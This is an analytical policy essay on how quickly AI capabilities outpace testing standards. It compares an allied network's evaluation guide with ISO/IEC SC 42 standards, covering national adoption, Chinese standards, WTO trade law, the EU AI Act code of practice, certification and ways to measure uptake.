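The research organisation METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task they complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a doubling time of "roughly every four months", and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires an 80% success rate.

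| Time | Doublings at 89 days | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months, the Network's first guide | 6.8 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 36 months, one ISO/IEC project | 12.3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| 50 months, the sequence with a mature draft | 17.1 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| 62 months, the plain sequence | 21.2 | 15.5 | 8.9 |

If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, and models can handle a one-hour task when the allies start, they could handle a 32-hour task when the allies finish 20 months later. After nine doublings, which would take three years, they could handle a 512-hour task, or about 13 working weeks.

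These figures call for considerable caution. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it cannot check either the 32-hour or the 13-week figure. The rate has also changed at least once, and nobody knows whether it will hold until 2030. The tasks are mostly software work, which is a poor guide to how well a model can advise on biology. People also cannot rely on a model that succeeds half the time.

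Doublings of a time horizon don't measure how fast a testing standard goes out of date. A rule that evaluators must report a margin of error will be just as sound after nine doublings, while a rule that caps an agent at 2.5 million tokens went out of date within a year. NAAIMES tells evaluators of frontier models to check whether a test is saturated. That advice will still apply when the tests now in use are obsolete, though the software packages NAAIMES recommends for finding tests may not last as long.

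Open models, whose weights anyone can download, set a more concrete deadline. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The figure is old, and Epoch expected the gap to shrink. If the allies begin work on a test when a closed model shows a dangerous capability, their text might be ready around the time an open model catches up. The international standard, in month 50 or later, would arrive more than two years after that, and developers can't recall an open model once they have released it.

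Özcan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They would ideally like formal global standards such as ISO certification to govern the release of open models, but they call those processes "sluggish" compared with AI's progress. In the meantime, they want the safety institutes to work out risk thresholds and document their test methods. They doubt that every institute will give this work the same priority, because the institutes have different mandates. An allied text that fills the gap therefore depends on the institutes' willingness to keep working on it.

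### How the two texts drift apart

The allies have good reason to revise their guide as soon as they learn something, but ISO/IEC will want to avoid frequent changes to a standard that auditors and companies have already bought and implemented.

Suppose the allies publish version 1 in month 20 and revise it once a year. In the plain sequence, SC 42's experts can copy improvements into their draft until the enquiry version goes out in month 50, when the allies are on version 3. Delegates can still make technical changes after the enquiry vote, but that requires another vote, so most drafters will resist. When the standard appears in month 62, the allies are on version 4. If ISO/IEC doesn't revise the standard before a review five years later, the allies will by then be on version 9 and the international text will still match version 3.

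Some differences between the two texts are harmless. If version 4 adds a field to a report, an evaluator in Brazil who follows the international standard will produce a shorter report, and a reader in London can see what is missing. But if version 4 changes how to calculate a score, the evaluator in Brazil and one who follows version 4 will publish scores that look comparable but aren't. That is worse than having no common standard, because readers will trust the comparison.

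The Network's guide is already open to drift because it cites NIST AI 800-2, which NIST can revise alone. For agents and other subjects outside its scope, the guide refers readers to work by METR, RAND and others, who can revise or withdraw that work without telling the Network. SC 42 would have to decide which versions of these documents to cite.

Besides the international text, the allies would have to keep their guide in line with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer that operates in Europe could therefore face the code, the allied guide and an ISO/IEC standard, which would call for much the same evidence in different words and be revised on different schedules.

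SC 42 has already faced a version of this problem. In 2022 it published its basic standards on AI terminology (ISO/IEC 22989) and machine learning (ISO/IEC 23053). By September 2024 it had projects to amend both, and it listed amendments for generative AI among its extensions of existing work. An April 2024 resolution set a 36-month timeframe for the amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, with publication due on 26 October 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). If it is published on schedule, users of the original text will have waited about four years for the update.

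### Keeping the framework and replacing the methods

The simplest remedy is to put only durable material in the standard, such as instructions for evaluators to state the purpose of a test, keep the logs, record the model version and report uncertainty. The test methods would go in separate documents, and the allies or SC 42 could replace one without changing the rest.

SC 42 has already begun to divide its work on testing into parts. Its 2024 plan outlined eight parts for the 42119 series, starting with an introduction and going on to the testing of particular kinds of system. A part on red-teaming language models was under discussion. A working group also listed evaluation criteria and evaluation methodology as separate items. If the methods change, the committee can revise one part and leave the others in force.

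As with MLCommons' benchmarks, the weakness is that countries vote on the framework but not on the methods that determine how demanding a test is. If SC 42 maintains the methods instead, every replacement needs a ballot, and the allies have to wait again. Drafters could ease this tradeoff by setting limits in the standard, such as requiring results from at least two independent laboratories for any new method, and letting the methods change freely within those limits.

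Swapping methods also does little for subjects whose framework is unsettled. It won't help with agents, for example, until evaluators agree on what counts as a pass.

### Technical Specifications and early revision

A Technical Specification skips the enquiry stage, so it is quicker to publish and replace. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) dates the final draft of the testing specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 to 26 May 2025 and the start of its publication stage to 5 August, ten weeks later. If drafting took the 24 months assumed above, a specification would come out after about 27 months and a full standard after 36. Publishing a specification would therefore bring the international text in the plain sequence forward from month 62 to about month 53.

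A Technical Specification saves a modest nine months because most of the time still goes on drafting, so it helps most when combined with a mature allied text. If the drafting time were halved, the specification would appear around month 41, about a month sooner than a full standard started in SC 42 with no allied stage.

SC 42 can revise a standard before five years have passed, and it often has. It published ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, in 2023 and had listed a revision by September 2024. It published the first edition of its collection of AI use cases in 2021 and the second in 2024. By contrast, ISO still listed the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as current in June 2026, two and a half years after publication.

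If a committee waits for a five-year review and then spends 36 months on the revision, eight years pass between editions. Starting the same revision on the day of publication cuts the gap to three years, but it keeps the same experts permanently at work on one standard, and three years is still a long time compared with an allied text that changes every year.

An amendment changes only part of a text, but it can be scheduled to take as long as a new standard. The amendment to ISO/IEC 23053 has the same 36-month timeframe as a new standard, and its schedule put the first committee consultation two years in. The allies shouldn't count on amendments being quick unless SC 42 agrees to limit them to very narrow changes, such as revising one definition or adding one reporting field.

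### A named body to maintain the text

All of these remedies work only if someone notices that the texts have diverged and acts. Under ISO/IEC's adoption process, the proposer must show that someone will maintain the document. If the text goes through an ordinary project instead, maintenance falls to SC 42, which has no duty to monitor what the allies publish.

The obvious candidates for keeping both texts current all have drawbacks. NIST doesn't plan to maintain its zero draft on testing once a standards body has taken it on. The Network would know its own guide best, but it doesn't appear to be a legal entity. Britain coordinates it for 2026, according to UK AISI, and if another member takes over in 2027, it may have other priorities. SC 42's joint working group on testing has authority to revise the international text but can't control the allied one.

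It would probably be best to split the work. The working group would be responsible for the framework, and one named institute would be responsible for the methods on the Network's behalf, with a budget and a published contact. Each time the allies revised their guide, the institute would send SC 42 a list of changes, separating contradictions that need prompt attention from additions that can wait. The working group would then have to respond within a fixed period, say three months, either by opening an amendment or by recording why it prefers the existing text.

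The allies should also adopt SC 42's amendments into their own text. The governments behind the Common Criteria did this with ISO/IEC's changes, though the changes they had to copy were minor. If the Network instead treated SC 42's amendments as mistakes to correct in the next allied version, the two texts would start to diverge again as soon as the standard was published.

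## From published standard to actual use inside and outside the alliance

Keeping an allied text and an international one aligned is worth the effort only if people use them. The best evidence on uptake comes from ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. No allied venue wrote it, and it covers management, not model testing. But national bodies, lawmakers, auditors and developers have had almost three years to respond to it, so it shows how far ISO/IEC status helps a text get used.

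### National adoption

At least 40 countries have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard or had until September 2026 to do so. A national body can adopt an international standard identically, with at most small editorial changes, or modify it and mark any technical changes. Identical editions are the norm for ISO/IEC 42001. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024) and ANSI's web store all list one, and an Irish standards shop lists others for Denmark and Norway. The Japanese edition is JSA's *情報技術－人工知能－マネジメントシステム* (2025).

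| Country or group | National edition | Months after ISO/IEC publication |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | February 2024 | 2 |
| India | July 2024 | 7 |
| Singapore, United States | 2024 | 12 at most |
| China | November 2024 | 11 |
| Japan | August 2025 | 20 |
| 34 European countries | Approved in March 2026, with a deadline of September 2026 | 27 to approval, 33 to the deadline |

The European total comes from one decision by CEN, the European standards organisation, to approve the text without changes. According to the European edition's foreword, CEN's members must publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Those members include Germany, Italy and Türkiye, which have no seat in the International Network. An allied guide has no comparable route into the national catalogues of countries that didn't write it.

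The earlier estimates of the two-stage route also leave out the time national adoption takes. A Japanese company that waited for its national edition got the text 20 months after one that bought the ISO/IEC original. But a national body can start before ISO/IEC publishes the standard. China ordered its national project almost a year before publication, on 30 December 2022, according to the project's entry in a Chinese standards library, *人工智能 管理体系* ("Artificial intelligence management system").

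Adoption gives the text a national number and often a translation, but companies remain free to ignore it.

### Which texts China adopts and which it rewrites

China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is equivalent to the original. According to a reseller's translation of its foreword, the drafters changed only the title, to fit China's existing standards. The drafters included Huawei, Ant Group and Alibaba Cloud, along with one American company, Rockwell Automation.

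In October 2025 China published GB/T 46347-2025, a standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risk. The standard takes its risk management process mainly from an existing Chinese standard and adds a description of how the process works for AI from SC 42's ISO/IEC 23894. It also takes into account the risks in China's own AI Safety Governance Framework, according to its foreword and introduction. Its capability levels and assessment method are additions that ISO/IEC 23894 doesn't have. The introduction mentions "ideological erosion" as an ethical risk, a concern that many other governments would not put in a standard.

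SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) calls the result "neither an adoption nor a modification" of the ISO/IEC text. The report covers a December 2025 meeting of the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. SESEC is a post in China held by a European standards expert.

China leads SC 42's work on ISO/IEC TS 25568, a specification on handling the risks of generative AI. Experts from Alibaba Cloud contribute to it, and they also drafted a proposal for a Chinese standard that uses the international draft as its framework. But one of them said at the same meeting that the ISO/IEC specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. SESEC expects the Chinese standard to differ too much from the international one to count even as a modified adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish their version before ISO/IEC finished its own, to gain a first-mover advantage.

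A country can lead an international project and still decline to adopt the resulting standard. This weakens the case for the two-stage route, whose supporters hope that taking part in SC 42 will make countries more willing to use its texts.

Testing looks harder still. China published three national standards for large language models in 2025, including one on metrics and test methods, while SC 42 was still drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in two of the three. By December 2025 China's plans covered 344 AI standards, up from 280 in July. Yang Lei, an official at the institute that runs the Chinese committee, said China had relied on foreign testing and evaluation methods and was moving to its own.

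These cases suggest that China will adopt a general management standard almost word for word but prefers its own texts for standards that specify which risks matter or how to test for them. Three or four cases are too few to establish a rule, but an allied testing standard would be of the second kind, so the allies should expect China to borrow parts of it at most.

### Why trade law favours international standards

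The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives governments a reason to build their laws on international standards. Its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade separates technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which are voluntary. Three of its provisions matter here, as the WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's court of appeal, set out in 2012:

- Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists or is nearly complete. It can decline if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate goal.
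- Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows an international standard benefits from a presumption that it doesn't create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Another country can try to rebut this.
- Under Annex 1, an international body is one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.

Suppose Brazil required companies to test AI products in a particular way before selling them, and Japan complained that the rule was a trade barrier. Japan would have to overcome the presumption if the rule followed an ISO/IEC standard. If it followed the Network's guide instead, Brazil would have to defend it without the presumption, even if the guide gave better advice.

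In 2000 the WTO committee that oversees the agreement adopted six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the concerns of developing countries. The Appellate Body decided that it could use them to interpret the agreement, so they matter in disputes.

Under these rules, ISO and IEC aren't the only bodies that can issue international standards. The Appellate Body noted that the agreement, unlike the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, doesn't list the organisations whose standards count. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, argues that whether a standard is international depends on how it was developed, not on which body developed it. ASTM has an interest in that reading because it competes with ISO.

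### The tuna ruling and invitation-only bodies

The 2012 ruling came from Mexico's challenge to American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tinned tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition from an international agreement on dolphin conservation. A WTO panel had found that the group behind the agreement was an international standards organisation, partly because its members could invite any country to join.

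The Appellate Body reversed that finding and held that the group wasn't open to all WTO members. Existing members had to agree by consensus before inviting a country, and Mexico hadn't shown that countries that asked for an invitation got one automatically. The judges also said that a body must be open without discrimination "at every stage of standards development", not just at some point in its history. The United States, which had argued that a body isn't open if countries can join only by invitation, won on this point.

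The American government now belongs to the Network, which has the same weakness because it chooses its own members. By the Appellate Body's reasoning, the Network's guides are not international standards, no matter how many evaluators use them.

The judges did not require a body to be a formal organisation, to have standards as its main task or to have produced more than one standard. The Network could probably remove its biggest legal obstacle by admitting any country that applied, but it would then lose the small membership that was supposed to let it work quickly.

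Submitting the text to SC 42 avoids the problem because every country's standards body can join ISO or IEC. But if SC 42 adopts a finished text without editing it, a country that dislikes the standard could argue that the real drafting took place in a closed group, and that it never had the "meaningful opportunities to contribute" that the six principles call for. The sponsor would reply that ISO/IEC, which is open, approved the text. The judges in the tuna case didn't have to settle this question because they decided the case on membership. The objection would be much weaker if the text went through an ordinary project, in which every member can propose changes.

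Trade law also offers less help than its supporters sometimes imply. The duty in Article 2.4 applies only to governments that decide to regulate. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments keep some flexibility over which standard they choose and how they use it, and that this has caused friction in WTO committees, negotiations and disputes. The agreement covers products and how they are made, so it might not apply at all to a frontier model that people use over the internet, which may count as a service.

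### Laws that cite standards, and laws that avoid them

A few laws already refer to international standards on AI. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, named ISO/IEC 42001 alongside NIST's risk framework as a benchmark for a company's risk management programme. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. The law doesn't specify which ones, so an international standard on testing for dangerous capabilities could become relevant under it once published.

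EU law can bypass an ISO/IEC standard that the EU's own standards bodies have adopted. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system. A provider gets a legal presumption of compliance by following a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission then cites in the Official Journal.

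The European bodies wrote their own draft standard for the AI Act, prEN 18286, although ISO/IEC 42001 looks like a natural candidate. They opened the draft to public comment in October 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, using risk criteria the organisation sets itself, whereas the AI Act concerns harm from a particular system to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Harmonised standards normally carry an annex that matches their clauses to the law, but the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 appears to add only a foreword to the ISO/IEC text.

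A company in Germany can therefore be certified to a standard that is international, European and German, and still need a different standard to get the presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act.

The EU relied even less on ISO/IEC for general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in about nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. SC 42 has no standard on these risks that the EU could have used instead.

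Under the Act, developers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard replaces it. An allied text could enter European law as that standard, but it would have to pass through SC 42, then the European standards bodies, and then the Commission, which could still refuse to cite it. The Network's members might do better to offer their methods directly to the EU's AI Office, which already belongs to the Network and oversees the code.

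China has also tied its AI rules to national standards. According to SESEC, its three standards for large language models support its regulations on generative AI and synthetic content. A developer that sells in China, Europe and California could face three sets of legal expectations, none of which depends on an ISO/IEC test of a frontier model.

### Certification

A reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find, so evidence comes mostly from individual announcements.

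In August 2024 the China Quality Certification Centre issued Alibaba Cloud an AI management system certificate, which it called the first in the field from IQNet, an international association of certification bodies (China Quality Certification Centre's *CQC Issued the First Artificial Intelligence Management System Certificate to Alibaba Cloud* (2024)). This was eight months after ISO/IEC published the standard and three months before China's national edition came out, so a company can be certified without waiting for national adoption.

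Certification began quickly, before SC 42 had published ISO/IEC 42006, its rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Those rules didn't come out until 2025, so Alibaba Cloud's auditors and everyone else who issued early certificates worked without auditing rules specific to AI.

A count of certificates could also mislead, because each organisation decides which parts of itself its management system covers, and the requirements apply only to those parts. A developer could get a certificate that covers its cloud platform but not the team that trains its most capable model, and ten such certificates would be weaker evidence of frontier safety than one that covered that team.

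Certification of AI systems is further off than certification of the organisations behind them. *International Standards on AI*, a list from OIML, the intergovernmental body for rules on measuring instruments, includes a draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42007, on how to design certification schemes for AI systems. National bodies could send comments on it until 3 November 2026. SC 42 is writing it with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. It will be guidance for scheme designers, so someone would still have to write a scheme for frontier models, choose the tests and find laboratories with access to the models.

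Even then, governments would decide for themselves whose certificates to accept, as the Common Criteria countries did.

### What frontier developers follow

Several large developers have sought ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, though their governments did not require them. Besides Alibaba Cloud, Amazon's cloud business announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Business customers often ask suppliers for such certificates, which is probably a stronger motive than any country's adoption of the standard.

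None of these certificates shows that a model is free of dangerous capabilities, because auditors examine the company's management system, not the model. If a company decides to test whether its model could help someone develop biological weapons, the auditor can check that it ran the test. But a company that decides the test is unnecessary and explains why might still pass the audit.

China's risk standard has a similar limit. Its introduction says it focuses on how organisations manage risk when they apply AI systems, and gives bias, data leaks, hacking, deception and legal breaches as examples. Its listed drafters include SenseTime and iFlytek. DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose open models have attracted attention abroad, don't appear in the translated lists of drafters for this standard or for China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001. Their absence shows only that they didn't help write the standards,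 not that they ignore them.

To manage dangerous capabilities, developers rely on their own safety frameworks and, in Europe, on the code of practice. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among the first to sign the code, while Meta refused. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. An allied text might have similar coverage, with most leading Western developers adopting it, at least one important exception, and few Chinese competitors taking part.

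Chinese companies are plainly willing to adopt ISO/IEC standards when customers value the certificate, which is the strongest reason to want an international standard on capability testing. But such a standard may not be enough, because few customers ask whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon. A regulator would need to require testing to the standard, and Chinese regulators would probably want a Chinese text.

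### Paywalls

The price of a standard affects who can check companies' claims about it. ISO/IEC's texts on AI typically cost a few hundred Swiss francs at most. That is negligible for a frontier developer but might not be for a university laboratory in a poorer country, especially one that needs several parts of a series. Translations can cost more. One reseller charges $914 for an English version of China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 and $679 for the Chinese risk standard.

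Charging for standards hurts outsiders more than the organizations that use them. A journalist who reads that a company "conforms to ISO/IEC 42001" can't easily see what the company had to do without buying the standard. The Network's guide is free, so anyone can compare a developer's test report with it line by line. Fort argues that institutes could widen access to standards because they don't depend on royalties from selling them.

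Paywalls can also cause legal problems. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in giving people access to harmonised standards, because they are part of EU law. If regulators start to cite an ISO/IEC testing standard, they should expect similar demands for access.

The cheapest way to help evaluators who can't afford the official ISO/IEC version is to keep the allies' original text free. But if the two texts come to differ, these evaluators will follow the free one and may wrongly believe that they conform to both.

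### Telling formal adoption from changed practice

A national body can adopt a standard that no one in the country is able to apply. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) rates 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only seven had similarly stable organisation, resources and political will to put governance into practice. Six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 40% had them for red-teaming and safety audits.

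The conference is based in China, and its writing group worked mainly at Chinese institutions. The conference warns that the ratings aren't a ranking. They measure arrangements that countries have announced, so the real gap between writing standards and checking them may be wider.

Each measure of uptake has a formal sign that is easy to count and a practical one that takes more work to find.

| Measure | Formal sign | Evidence of changed practice |
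|---|---|---|
| National adoption | The text has a national number | Local evaluators publish reports that follow it |
| Reference in law | A law or regulator cites it | A regulator has rejected a report for failing to meet it |
| Certification | A company holds a certificate | The certificate covers the frontier model, and the audit led to a change |
| Frontier developers | A company says it follows the standard | Its model reports include information that they used to leave out |

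The last row would be the most useful for frontier safety, because developers publish reports with many of their models. Researchers could choose about ten items from the Network's guide, such as margins of error, the exact model version and the effort spent on prompting, and count how many appear in each report. They would need to begin now. If developers start reporting margins of error in 2027 because of the allied guide, and ISO/IEC publishes its standard in 2029, researchers who start counting in 2029 would not know how much of the reporting predated the international standard.

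The comparison should include developers from countries that took no part in the allied stage. If American and British reports improved after the allied guide and Chinese reports improved only after the ISO/IEC version, that would be good evidence that the second stage extends uptake. If Chinese reports improved at the same time as the others, the free allied guide was probably enough. If they never improved, the ISO/IEC vote led to formal adoption but little else.

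A report can also follow the format and still be wrong. An outside evaluator can check an open model by repeating the developer's test under the same settings and seeing whether the score falls within the stated margin of error, but would need the developer's cooperation to do the same for a closed model.
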